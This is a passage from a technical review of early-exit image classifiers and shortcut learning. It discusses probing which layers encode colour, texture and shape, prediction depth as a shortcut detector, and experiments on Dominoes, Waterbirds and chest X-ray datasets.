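The realistic rule comes closer to the ideal on easier pictures. The frozen VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 kept 92.8% accuracy using half the computation, compared with 93.1% using all of it. But even on CIFAR-10, the rule could not achieve the ideal 73% saving without losing accuracy. Using a quarter of the computation, the four frozen networks were between 57.6% and 87.9% accurate, while all of them exceeded 90% using the full computation.

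These savings also depend on the network processing pictures one at a time. Teerapittayanon and colleagues point out that in a batch, every picture must exit before the next batch can start, so one difficult picture delays the whole batch.

Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, argue that even the oracle stops processing some pictures too late. Their ideal rule stops when the current answer is right, and also when no later classifier would get the picture right. For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the 25% of pictures that no classifier gets right could then leave at the first exit. Average computation would fall from 57% to about 35% of the full network's, with no change in accuracy. The share of computation that counts as unnecessary therefore depends heavily on how you treat the pictures that no classifier gets right.

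This also explains why better-calibrated confidence isn't enough. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A calibrated classifier has low confidence in hopeless pictures, so they go through the whole network. When Kubaty and colleagues deliberately made an MSDNet overconfident, it traded off accuracy and computation better than the calibrated version.

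They then trained small add-on networks to predict the ideal stopping decision from the probabilities at the exits reached so far. With half the computation, this raised the accuracy of an early-exit ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet from 62.4% to 64.1%, and of a small vision transformer on ImageNet from 71.0% to 72.5%. With a quarter of the computation, the transformer's accuracy rose only from 39.7% to 40.2%. These gains are real but limited, which suggests that much of the oracle's advantage comes from information that isn't available at the early exits.

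Models that answer questions about pictures show a similar gap. In *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025), two existing exit rules made BLIP-2 about 1.6 times as fast on a standard set of questions, but lowered its accuracy from 81.8% to 75.2% with one rule and 76.9% with the other. The paper's own method sometimes did better than the full model, which the paper attributes to avoiding overthinking.

According to *FREE* (2025), the accuracy of internal classifiers in BLIP-2 first rises with depth, then dips in the middle layers. Adding a transformer layer to each classifier improved the results. So at least part of the dip occurred because the classifiers couldn't use the middle layers' output well, and those layers may still have contained the needed information.

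### Training with the exits attached

Joint training makes early exits work much better. With half the computation, VGG-16 reached 56.2% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet when Kaya and colleagues trained it jointly with its classifiers, compared with 44.2% when they froze it before training the classifiers. Its sixth classifier reached 63.1%, more than the original network reached at full depth. This seems to contradict the damage that Huang and colleagues found, but the two studies weighted the losses differently. Huang and colleagues gave the intermediate and final losses equal weight, while Kaya and colleagues started each internal loss at a weight of 0.01 and gradually raised it to that classifier's share of the total computation.

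*How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik et al., 2024) compares training classifiers on a frozen network, training everything jointly from the start, and training the network alone first, then everything together, which the paper calls mixed training. The table shows the results for a very small vision transformer on ImageNet, using a confidence rule to decide when to exit.

| Average cost allowed | Frozen | Joint | Mixed |
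|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.2% | 36.4% | 35.9% |
| 50% | 35.2% | 61.9% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 61.2% | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| 100% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 71.2% |

The frozen transformer does badly with a quarter of the computation, which suggests that few ImageNet answers can be read from its early layers after ordinary training. On Tiny ImageNet, larger, two-layer classifiers raised its accuracy with the same amount of computation from 26.4% to 34.0%. So, as with the dip in BLIP-2, a low score at an early exit partly reflects the classifier attached there.

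Joint training also produces a different network. Kubaty and colleagues trained a small ResNet in different ways, matched up the corresponding units of the resulting networks, and moved step by step from one set of weights to another. The loss stayed low all the way between the frozen and mixed versions, but the jointly trained version lay in a separate region, with high loss in between. Results from frozen networks are therefore the relevant ones for judging whether ordinary training settles answers early. Jointly trained networks show how early a network can answer when its training rewards early answers.

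In *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026) proved that this reward limits how much depth a ResNet needs. They borrow the idea of a turnpike from control theory, where the best path is like a driving route that joins the motorway quickly and stays on it for most of the trip, however long the trip is. In a jointly trained network, the turnpike is the stretch of layers where the training loss is already low.

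The proof assumes that some infinitely deep ResNet could have a training loss of at most βρ^k at its k-th exit, where β is a positive constant and ρ is less than 1. The total loss gives each early exit a weight of γ and the final loss a weight of 1. If this network is cut off at any depth, its total loss is at most γβ/(1 − ρ) + β, because the bounds on the exit losses form a geometric series. A network of the same depth trained as well as possible has a total loss no higher than this. Each exit whose loss is above a level ε adds at least γε to the total, so the number of such exits is at most the total divided by γε.

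For example, with β = 2, ρ = 0.8 and γ = 1, the total is at most 12, so at most 24 exits can have a loss above 0.5. This limit is the same whether the network has 50 blocks or 500.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, ResNets with 18, 36 and 54 blocks reached nearly 100% training accuracy within 30 blocks. The theorem covers only training images. On test images, the loss fell at first and then rose again with depth. Test accuracy levelled off much as training accuracy did, but the networks became more confident in their wrong answers as depth increased. The later layers made the probabilities worse while leaving most of the answers unchanged.

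The limit also depends on γ. In the example above, lowering γ from 1 to 0.1 raises the limit from 24 exits to 60. When Püttschneider and colleagues varied γ in the 54-block network, the number of exits with a high loss was fairly stable for γ of 0.2 and above, but rose sharply as γ approached zero. Ordinary training puts no weight on early exits (γ = 0), in which case the theorem sets no limit.

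## In which layers can colour, texture and shape be read out?

A shortcut can settle a network's answer early only if the shortcut cue can be read out from the early layers. Prediction depth doesn't measure this, because its probes test for the network's final answer. To find where colour, texture or shape can be read out, researchers fit probes that predict the feature itself, whatever task the network was trained for.

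### Pictures with independent features

Features are often correlated in photographs, so a probe that seems to read a banana's shape may be reading its colour. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, avoided this problem by generating their own pictures. Each shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. They made 100 versions of each combination, 100,000 pictures in all, and could choose subsets in which the three features were unrelated. In a second dataset, each picture shows a large letter built from small copies of another letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.

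They used ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network with five filter layers followed by three dense layers. They fitted linear probes after AlexNet's last filter layer and first two dense layers, and just before and after the step in ResNet-50 that averages over the grid. All of these are near the end of the network, so the results show which features remain readable in the upper layers, not where each one first becomes readable.

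Hermann and Lampinen first probed networks with random weights. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest feature to read out, followed by shape and then texture. This order held at every AlexNet layer they probed. Probes read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last filter layer and from ResNet-50. On the letter pictures, where chance accuracy is 4.3%, probes on AlexNet's last filter layer identified both the large and the small letters with more than 60% accuracy. In ResNet-50, the figure was about 25%. Accuracy fell through AlexNet's dense layers.

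An untrained network is therefore the right baseline for any claim about what a layer has learned. For example, a 60% score for letter shape in a trained AlexNet would be no better than the score with random weights. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that a probe on the second-to-last layer of a small dense network with random weights could recover the value of a single input at least 98% of the time. They also point out that colour can be read from any single pixel, so reading it requires no layers.

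### What happens to a feature the task doesn't need

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify one feature while the other two varied independently. The probes for the trained feature became more accurate, unless they were already perfect. The probes for the other two features, which the task didn't need, became less accurate than in the untrained network but stayed above chance. In AlexNet, these two features were most readable after the last filter layer and became less readable in each dense layer.

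They also trained networks on pictures in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. When the features were shape and colour, colour was almost perfectly readable from the trained AlexNet, while shape was less readable than before training, both after the last filter layer and after the first dense layer. When they were shape and texture, the network favoured shape. The network favoured whichever feature was more readable before training and partly lost the other.

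When the second feature only partly predicted the label, training generally left its readability unchanged or reduced it. The size of the drop hardly depended on how well the feature predicted the label, until it matched the first feature 90% of the time. It then became slightly more readable than in the untrained network.

### Shape and texture by stage

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, examined every stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They repainted photographs of single objects with five different textures. This gave them pairs of images with the same shape but different textures (one photograph in two textures) and pairs with the same texture but different shapes (two photographs in one texture). If a neuron's activations are strongly correlated across same-shape pairs, it carries information about shape. They summed these correlations over all the neurons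 in a layer, did the same for texture, and used a softmax to divide the layer into a shape share, a texture share and a remainder.

They also froze the network and trained a small read-out on each stage to mark which pixels belong to an object, and a separate read-out to predict each pixel's class. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the categories.

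| Stage | Neurons for shape | Neurons for texture | Outline score | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 70.6 | 50.9 |

The texture share is largest in the first stage and the shape share in the last, but both change slowly. The class of each pixel can barely be read out until stage 4, where the outline score is already close to its maximum.

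The early shape figures probably overstate how much shape the early layers encode. Islam and colleagues also tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which each neuron responds to only a small patch of the picture. A BagNet limited to patches 9 pixels wide can't detect the outline of a whole object, yet the method assigned 276 of its 2,048 final neurons, or 13.5%, to shape. The 12.5% in stage 1 is below that, so it may reflect short pieces of edge. The outline scores also need correcting, because the same read-out on the last stage of an untrained ResNet-50 scored 48.0, higher than stage 1 of the trained network. Islam and colleagues don't give untrained scores for the other stages, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 44.7 to 59.6 came from training.

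Training data mainly affected the last stages. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures repainted with random textures had a shape share of 26.2% in stage 5 instead of 17.0%, but the shares in its first three stages hardly differed.

### When probes disagree about texture

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that shape could be read out more accurately than texture at every convolutional layer of AlexNet, though the gap narrowed with depth. If texture is a shortcut that is easy for networks to learn, it should instead be readable before shape. The study fitted linear probes for shape and texture on pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a knife with the texture of an elephant. With 16 classes, guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probes were right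 about shape 77.9% of the time and about texture 65.6% of the time. In ResNet-50, just before average pooling, texture was ahead, at 80.9% against 66.2%.

The textures may have been unusually hard to identify. In an earlier experiment, people asked to sort the same pictures by texture were right only 14.2% of the time. The texture probes' accuracy may therefore understate how early ordinary textures can be read out.

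The same study also used a nearest-neighbour probe, the kind that prediction depth relies on, and found that shape had little influence on which pictures were close together, even though a linear probe could find it easily. The test looked at each picture's five nearest neighbours, leaving out pictures made from the same source images. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, the neighbours matched the picture's texture 60.5% of the time and its shape 4.3% of the time. In AlexNet's last filter layer, the figures were 12.6% for texture and 10.2% for shape, and about three quarters of the pictures matched neither.

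Lampinen and colleagues' experiments help explain this. They trained networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape through separate outputs, so all three features mattered equally. They then measured how much of the variation in activations near the end of the network each feature explained. Colour explained the most in plain convolutional networks, but shape explained the most in ResNets, even though ResNets still learned colour fastest. When each picture contained three objects and the labels had only two values, colour and texture explained more than shape in both types of network. A nearest-neighbour probe can miss a feature that explains little of the variation, even when the network computes it perfectly.

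### Vision transformers

In a filter network, early neurons respond only to small patches, so it is unsurprising that colour comes before objects. But a vision transformer can combine information from the whole picture in its first layer. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) tested whether colour still comes before objects there. For each neuron, they found the pictures that activated it most and used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, to choose the word that best fitted those pictures. They studied four vision transformers, each with 12 blocks, and a ResNet-50.

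Colour words dominated the neuron labels in the first layer of all four transformers and had almost disappeared by the last. In the first layer of one transformer, 19 neurons had the label "green". Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, plants and animals in the later ones. ResNet-50 followed much the same order, so the progression from colour to objects doesn't depend on filters that see only small patches.

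These labels show what single neurons respond to most, not what a probe could read from all of them together. Dorszewski and colleagues also kept only neurons whose label fitted better than average, about 310 to 330 of the 768 in each layer. Colour could therefore remain readable in the last layer without any neuron devoted to it. *Interpreting style–content parsing in vision–language models* makes this more plausible by reporting that the model's vision encoder strongly preserves information about a picture's style. According to Dorszewski and colleagues, a study of ResNets found that simple features stay available throughout the network because residual connections carry them forward. That study, *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), scored the complexity of 10,000 features of a ResNet-50 and found that watermark detectors were simpler than features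 related to trademarks. A watermark can serve as a shortcut if it appears mostly on pictures of one class.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) argues that scoring shape against texture hides how well a model represents either. Its test uses pairs of pictures that show different objects but are made of the same local pieces, arranged differently. Among 86 models, transformers trained without labels or with captions were the best at recognising both pictures.

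*Layer by layer, module by module* found that the output of a transformer block, where researchers usually attach a probe, isn't the best place to read from. It also found that probes on deeper layers do worse mainly because the test pictures differ from those used in pretraining. If colour, texture or shape becomes harder to read out near the end of a pretrained transformer, the cause may therefore be unfamiliar pictures.

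### Are shortcut features readable earlier than shape?

Colour can be read out directly from the pixels, before the first layer. The evidence on whether texture can be read out before shape is mixed. Texture has the largest share of neurons in the first stage of a ResNet-50, but shape was more readable than texture with linear probes throughout AlexNet's convolutional layers.

The background is harder to judge, because none of these studies measured how well a probe can tell water from land at each layer. Dorszewski and colleagues' categories don't help, because they group plants with animals, so a landbird and the forest behind it would fall in the same category. Water and forest differ in colour and texture, so a probe should be able to tell them apart in early layers, but this is an inference.

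*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses probes to separate objects from their backgrounds. The probes worked almost as well when both regions were filled with random textures or colours, which suggests that they relied on shape. However, simple baselines that divide a picture by texture also did quite well on these altered pictures. The probes also show only which part of a picture is background, while the Waterbirds shortcut depends on what kind of background it is.

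Some evidence on Waterbirds concerns the bird itself. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) fitted linear probes to each layer of networks for Waterbirds and for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Probes on the third-to-last layer generalised better to changed conditions than probes on the second-to-last. On CelebA, a probe on the fifth layer reached 80.6% worst-group accuracy without training on pictures from the changed conditions. So information that remains useful when the shortcut fails can be available before the final layers.

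Measuring the gap on Waterbirds would require two probes at every layer, one for the background and one for the bird. Both would need training pictures in which birds and backgrounds are evenly mixed, as in Hermann and Lampinen's datasets with unrelated features, because a probe for the bird could score about 95% on the original training set using only the background.

### Decodable and used

Colour is the simplest example of a feature that can be decoded from a network that doesn't use it. It is in the pixels, so a probe can read it from the first layer even when the network classifies by shape alone.

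A network's final layers can leave shape mostly unused too. After its dense layers had been retrained on ordinary photographs, AlexNet gave the texture's class for 41.2% of the pictures that combine one class's shape with another's texture, and the shape's class for 17.5%. Yet linear probes could read the shape from its filter layers 77.9% of the time.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to testing networks on pictures with conflicting shapes and textures because the texture covers the background as well as the object, which strengthens its signal. They removed one feature at a time instead. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept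 62% after the same shuffling.

The two changes weren't equally strong, however. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture information, while shuffling left about 18% of the shape information. Part of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore come from how much each change removed. Changing the picture also shows only that the network as a whole depends on a feature, not which layers use it.

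Finding which layers a network uses to classify a picture requires changing its activations. Islam and colleagues removed neurons from the last stage of ResNet-50. The outline score fell from 70.6 to 61.6 when they removed the 300 neurons most closely tied to shape, and to 66.3 when they removed the 300 most closely tied to texture. But these scores came from read-outs they had added, so the experiment shows which neurons the read-outs depended on, not which ones the network used to classify the picture.

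Lampinen and colleagues studied a small dense network that output whether an easy feature and a hard feature were present. For each feature, they took the difference between the activations expected when it was present and when it was absent. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference changed the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other, unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature explained less of the variation in the activations than the easy one, but a much smaller change was enough to alter the answer about it, so a feature can control an answer even when it is weak in the activations.

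The same test could show where a Waterbirds network relies on the background. You would take the average difference between activations for water and land backgrounds after block four, subtract it from the activations for a landbird over water, and run the remaining blocks. If the answer changed from "waterbird" to "landbird", the network was using that background signal at block four. If the answer stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because later blocks might recover the background from what the subtraction left.

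## Are images classified by a shortcut settled in earlier layers?

Murali and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with a shortcut and on similar data without one, and the average prediction depth was lower with the shortcut each time. Baldock and colleagues defined prediction depth for a single image, but most of these results are averages over whole datasets. An average can fall even if the answers that rely on the shortcut aren't the ones settled in early layers.

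### Harmful and benign shortcuts

Murali and colleagues argue that a shortcut harms a network only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. Their example is a network that sorts digits into even and odd. Suppose every even digit in the training set has a small composite number in the corner of its picture, and every odd digit has a small prime number. The corner number predicts the label perfectly, but telling primes from composites is hard, so the network ignores it and reads the digit. If every odd digit has a white patch in the corner instead, the network learns the patch and fails on pictures without it. Murali and colleagues call the prime number a benign shortcut and the patch a harmful one.

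Their formal definition compares two difficulties. Let Ψ(X, y) be how difficult it is for a given model to predict the label y from the picture X in the training data. The shortcut s is harmful for that model if

Ψ(X, y) < Ψ(X, y | do(s)).

The term do(s) means that the experimenters set the shortcut without regard to the label, so it is no longer predictive. A shortcut is harmful if the task becomes harder for the model once the shortcut stops working. Average prediction depth is one way to measure Ψ. If a network needs 2 layers on average with the white patch and 6 without it, the patch is harmful.

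The same shortcut can be harmful to one model and benign to another. Deep Sets, for example, cuts a picture into pieces, processes each piece separately and combines the results, ignoring where the pieces came from. If even digits have a white patch at the bottom left and odd digits have one at the bottom right, Deep Sets can't tell the two patches apart, but a multilayer perceptron can.

When Ψ is prediction depth, a harmful shortcut lowers the depth by definition, so finding that it does proves nothing. Experiments need to test whether depth predicts which feature a network will rely on.

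### Two pictures in one

Murali and colleagues tested this with Dominoes, which are images made by stacking one small image on top of another. The bottom image is the core feature and the top one is the shortcut. In one version, the bottom is a coat or a dress from Fashion-MNIST and the top is a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, with each garment always paired with the same digit. The other images came from CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes and cars) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). In one case, the shortcut was a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels on one of two KMNIST classes.

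They trained a ResNet18 four times on each combination and tested it on new pictures of the same kind and on pictures with the top half blanked out. A network that uses only the top half should fall to about 50% accuracy on the blanked pictures. The numbers in brackets are the average prediction depths of the datasets.

| Top half (shortcut) | Bottom half (core) | Accuracy, whole picture | Accuracy, top half blank |
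|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.74% | 99.5% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5) | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| KMNIST with patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.78% |

The ranking also includes SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, at 5.9. When the shortcut had the greater depth, the network used the core feature almost exclusively. In two of the three cases where the shortcut had the lower depth, the network used only the shortcut. Accuracy on whole pictures was about 99% or higher in every row, so it didn't reveal when the network relied on the shortcut.

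The last row is an exception. Its 68.78% has a standard deviation of 20.03 points across the four runs, so some of those networks must have relied on the digit much more than others. Murali and colleagues attribute this to the small gap in depth, about 1 layer, compared with 1.7 and 2.8 in the other two cases. They argue that when two features are almost equally easy, the random starting weights determine which one the network picks up. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one pair of datasets, and the experiment doesn't show how large the gap must be before the choice becomes predictable.

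The depths don't seem to come from the Dominoes networks, because the same six averages appear with another experiment, which used VGG16s. So the experiment shows that a dataset's depth on its own predicts whether a network will use it as a shortcut, but not at which layer a Dominoes network settled its answers.

It also isn't clear that layers matter for this prediction. Murali and colleagues also measured difficulty by training several linear models, which have no intermediate layers, on each dataset and averaging the entropy of their predictions. The average was 0.107 for KMNIST with a patch in every class, 0.491 for MNIST, 0.527 for Fashion-MNIST, 1.04 for KMNIST without the patch and 1.593 for CIFAR-10. Prediction depth puts the datasets in the same order, as Kwok and colleagues would expect of two measures of difficulty.

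### A white patch and a grassy field

The strongest result is for KMNIST with a white patch added to all ten classes, in a different position for each. Murali and colleagues trained one VGG16 on these pictures and another on the originals. The average prediction depth was 1.06 with the patch and 5.25 without it. The network trained with the patch got only about 8% of the original pictures right, no better than guessing among ten classes, while the other got about 98%. The patch was the only difference between the training sets, and the first network's low accuracy on the originals shows that it depended on the patch.

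The result is weaker for photographs of animals. Murali and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a set in which 90% of the cows were on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. The network reached 97.2% accuracy in training, and many pictures had a prediction depth of 1. On test pictures with the pairing reversed, accuracy was 59.9%. When they trained on equal numbers of each animal on each background, prediction depths moved towards later layers, and accuracy on the reversed pictures rose to 80.2%. A similar experiment with dogs outdoors and lizards on rock also produced a peak in prediction depth at layer 1, with 87.2% accuracy in training and 63.9% on reversed pictures.

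The network relied on the background less than the peak at layer 1 suggests. It got 59.9% of the reversed pictures right, whereas a network that used only the background would get nearly all of them wrong. The animal must therefore have decided the answer in many cases.

The nearest-neighbour probe could explain the difference, because it predicts from the true labels of training pictures, which here correlate with the background. Suppose layer 1 groups pictures purely by background. A cow on grass then has 29 neighbours on grass, and if there are as many cows as birds, about 26 of the 29 are cows. The probe predicts "cow" at layer 1, and if the later probes do too, the picture gets a depth of 1, even when the network's final answer depends entirely on the shape of the cow.

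In the balanced training set, the same cow would have about 14 or 15 cows among its 29 neighbours. Murali and colleagues discard votes between 40% and 60%, so the early layers could not settle the answer. The depth would therefore rise after balancing even if the two networks processed the picture in the same way. A low depth on unbalanced data shows that the background is easy to read and predicts the label, but not that the network used it. The KMNIST result is stronger evidence, because the accuracy of 8% on clean pictures shows that the network used the shortcut.

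A better test would store a balanced set of pictures labeled with the network's own answers. If the network classified by the animal, pictures with the same background would have mixed labels, and the early probes would give no clear answer. If it classified by the background, the early probes would match its answers.

The test could also compare pictures within a single network. With Waterbirds, for example, researchers could paste the same bird onto both land and water. If the network's answer changes, the background determines the answer for that bird. If it stays the same, the bird probably does. Researchers could then address the question directly by comparing the prediction depths of the two groups, among pictures with the same final answer. Averages for separately trained networks can't do this, because removing a shortcut changes the whole network as well as the evidence in each picture.

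### Chest X-rays

Medical images can contain unintended shortcuts. Murali and colleagues trained a DenseNet121, a 121-layer network, to detect COVID-19 in a dataset whose positive and negative X-rays came from different collections. They trained another to detect pneumonia, with 90% of the ill patients from one hospital dataset and 90% of the healthy ones from another. In both networks, the predictions for most images settled in layers 1 to 4. Both diseases are hard for people to recognise in an X-ray, and heat maps at layer 4 highlighted regions outside the lungs, so the networks probably relied on differences between the collections.

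These heat maps came from Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of a picture that most influence a chosen output. Murali and colleagues applied it to a version of the neighbour vote at each layer, so the map for layer 4 shows what influences the vote at that layer, not what influences the network's final answer.

Their third dataset comes only from the NIH and has a well-known shortcut. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays of patients with the condition show a drain, and a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. The NIH data don't record which patients have drains, so the researchers trained another network to detect them, using radiology reports from a different hospital dataset, and applied it to the NIH images.

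The pneumothorax network's AUC, the probability that it gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one, was 0.94 when the ill patients had drains and 0.74 when they didn't. The healthy patients were the same in both cases. The gap suggests that the network relies on drains, but part of it could arise because doctors are more likely to insert a drain for a large pneumothorax, which may also be easier to see.

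The distribution of depths was less skewed than in the other two X-ray datasets, with peaks around layers 4, 40 and 88. The early peaks were visible after one epoch, and the heat maps for the early layers showed image artefacts and chest drains. In a dataset where every ill patient had a drain, the average depth was 53.43, compared with 75.33 in one where none did. Both datasets again had the same healthy patients.

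These averages are about 44% and 62% of the way through the network. Pictures in the dataset with drains settled earlier on average, but not in the first few layers. Both averages include healthy patients, so neither gives the average depth of only the pictures that show drains. If most pictures settle around layers 4, 40 or 88, the average can be 53 even though few settle near that layer.

Drains are also a fairly complex feature for a shortcut. Murali and colleagues trained a network with a single filter layer to detect them, and its AUC was 0.58, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing. A DenseNet therefore probably could not recognise drains in its first layer or two.

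A peak in the early layers can arise without a shortcut. MNIST has an average depth of 2.2 without any planted shortcut, because simple digits are easy to tell apart, and ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures of small garden birds are settled early too. Murali and colleagues therefore treat an early peak as suspicious mainly when the task should be hard, as pneumothorax detection is for radiologists. This judgement relies on medical knowledge, which the depths don't provide. A network might also detect a legitimate sign of disease more easily than a radiologist does.

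### Depth and usable information

Murali and colleagues explain their results with V-usable information, which measures how much a set of models, V, can learn about the label from the input. Here V is the set of filter networks of a given size. Ordinary mutual information doesn't account for computation, so encrypting a picture without losing information leaves its mutual information with the label unchanged, even though a network could no longer classify it.

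For a single picture x with the label y, the measure is

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y).

The model g gets no pictures as input, so g[∅](y) is the probability it gives the label y based only on how common each class is. The model g′ is trained on the pictures, and g′[x](y) is the probability it gives y for picture x. With two equally common classes, g gives 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. If g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the second term is −0.15 and the picture has 0.85 bits of usable information. If g′ gives 0.5, the picture has none.

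The average usable information over a dataset is the uncertainty about the label without the images minus the uncertainty that remains with them. If the mix of labels is the same with and without a shortcut, the first term is also the same, so lower remaining uncertainty means more usable information.

| Dataset | Average depth | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, ill patients all have drains | 53.43 | 0.1171 |
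| NIH, no ill patient has a drain | 75.33 | 0.2321 |
| KMNIST with patch | 1.06 | 0.0024 |
| KMNIST without patch | 5.25 | 0.0585 |

Murali and colleagues conclude that networks learn shortcuts because shortcuts have more usable information than core features. The KMNIST figures are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Without the patch, the remaining uncertainty about the label is only 0.0585, out of more than 2 for ten equally common classes. A VGG16 can therefore extract almost all the information it needs from the characters alone, so the patch adds very little. Yet the network trained with the patch learned nothing useful about the characters. How easily or how soon a network can learn a feature seems to matter more here than how much information the feature eventually provides.

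They also prove that if one dataset's pictures settle sufficiently earlier than another's, the first dataset has more usable information. The key assumption is that the depths of the two datasets are well separated. This means that for some layers L and K, with L no later than K, and some fraction ψ below one half, at least 1 − ψ of the pictures with the shortcut must settle by layer L, and at least 1 − ψ of the pictures without it must settle after layer K.

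The proof needs three further assumptions. The layers after any point in the trained network must extract as much information as layers of that kind can. The layers after K must be able to imitate a vote among 29 neighbours. The information available to that vote must rise by at least τ and at most ε at every layer.

Let N be the number of layers, δ the information at which a vote counts as settled, and m the value of −log p for the rarest class, where p is its share of the data. The proof then gives two bounds:

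- with the shortcut, usable information is at least (1 − ψ)δ + (K − L)τ;
- without it, usable information is at most (1 − ψ)δ + (N − K)ε + ψm.

Comparing them gives the result if (K − L)τ ≥ (N − K)ε + ψm. The stated assumptions don't guarantee this inequality, because τ can be very small.

The condition is hard to meet even in a favourable case. Murali and colleagues illustrate their assumptions with a 121-layer network in which 80% of the pictures with the shortcut settle by layer 16, so N = 121, L = 16 and ψ = 0.2. With two equally common classes, m is 1 bit. The total information also can't exceed 1 bit, so if it increases at every layer, the average increase is at most 1/121 bit. If both τ and ε equal 1/121, the condition holds only when K is at least 81. So the proof would apply if 80% of the pictures without the shortcut settled after layer 81.

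The chest drain data don't fit this example. If 80% of the pictures in the dataset with drains had settled by layer 16, their average depth could be at most 37, but it was 53.43. The proposition can explain a very large gap in depth, and the gap in KMNIST might be large enough, but a lower average alone isn't enough for it to apply. It also concerns how much information a network can extract, and doesn't show which feature the network will learn to use in training.

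### Finding the layers where a shortcut appears

Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, used prediction depth to detect shortcuts in medical images and find the layers where they appear. According to Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Boland's team trained one two-class network on ordinary images and another on images with a planted shortcut that always accompanied one class. The shortcuts were small red squares and semi-transparent curved lines, and one of the datasets was CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Both networks then classified the same test images, in which the shortcut was equally common in both classes. The team used a t-test to check whether the networks' average prediction depths differed by more than chance would explain.

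Prediction depth alone doesn't identify the layers involved, so Boland and colleagues combined it with KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. They report that the method isolated the layers where a shortcut appeared, across several shortcuts, architectures and datasets. They also found that a shortcut's visual complexity, its depth in the network and the network's reliance on it are correlated.

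Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcuts were all artificial and that the method needs a reference dataset without the shortcut, which a hospital usually won't have. Like the comparisons for KMNIST and the cows, the design also compares one trained network with another.

For *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained ResNet-18s on 2,914 CheXpert images, half of them showing a pneumothorax, with and without a planted shortcut. The shortcut was either faint noise over the whole image or a small square. They fitted linear probes to the layers and measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its probability from 0.5. With noise, the probes on the earliest layers were far more confident than those of the network trained without a shortcut. With squares, a large difference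 appeared only in the later layers. These results don't measure prediction depth, because a probe could be confident in an answer that a later layer reverses.

Their results also give some idea of how reliance on the shortcut varies with depth. The table shows, for CheXpert, the gap between how often the network detected the disease when the shortcut agreed with the label and when it conflicted. A gap of 1 means the network detected every case when the shortcut agreed and none when it conflicted.

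| Strength of the shortcut in training | Noise | Square, fixed position | Square, random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| 95% | 0.939 | 0.912 | 0.791 |
| 85% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.423 |
| 75% | 0.445 | 0.387 | 0.201 |

When the shortcut was perfect, the networks relied on it almost completely, whether it appeared early or late. With a weaker shortcut, reliance on the fixed square was close to reliance on the noise, although the square appeared in later layers. Reliance fell much more when the square moved around. On skin lesion images, the order changed at 85%, where noise had the smallest gap of the three. So depth and reliance are at best loosely correlated.

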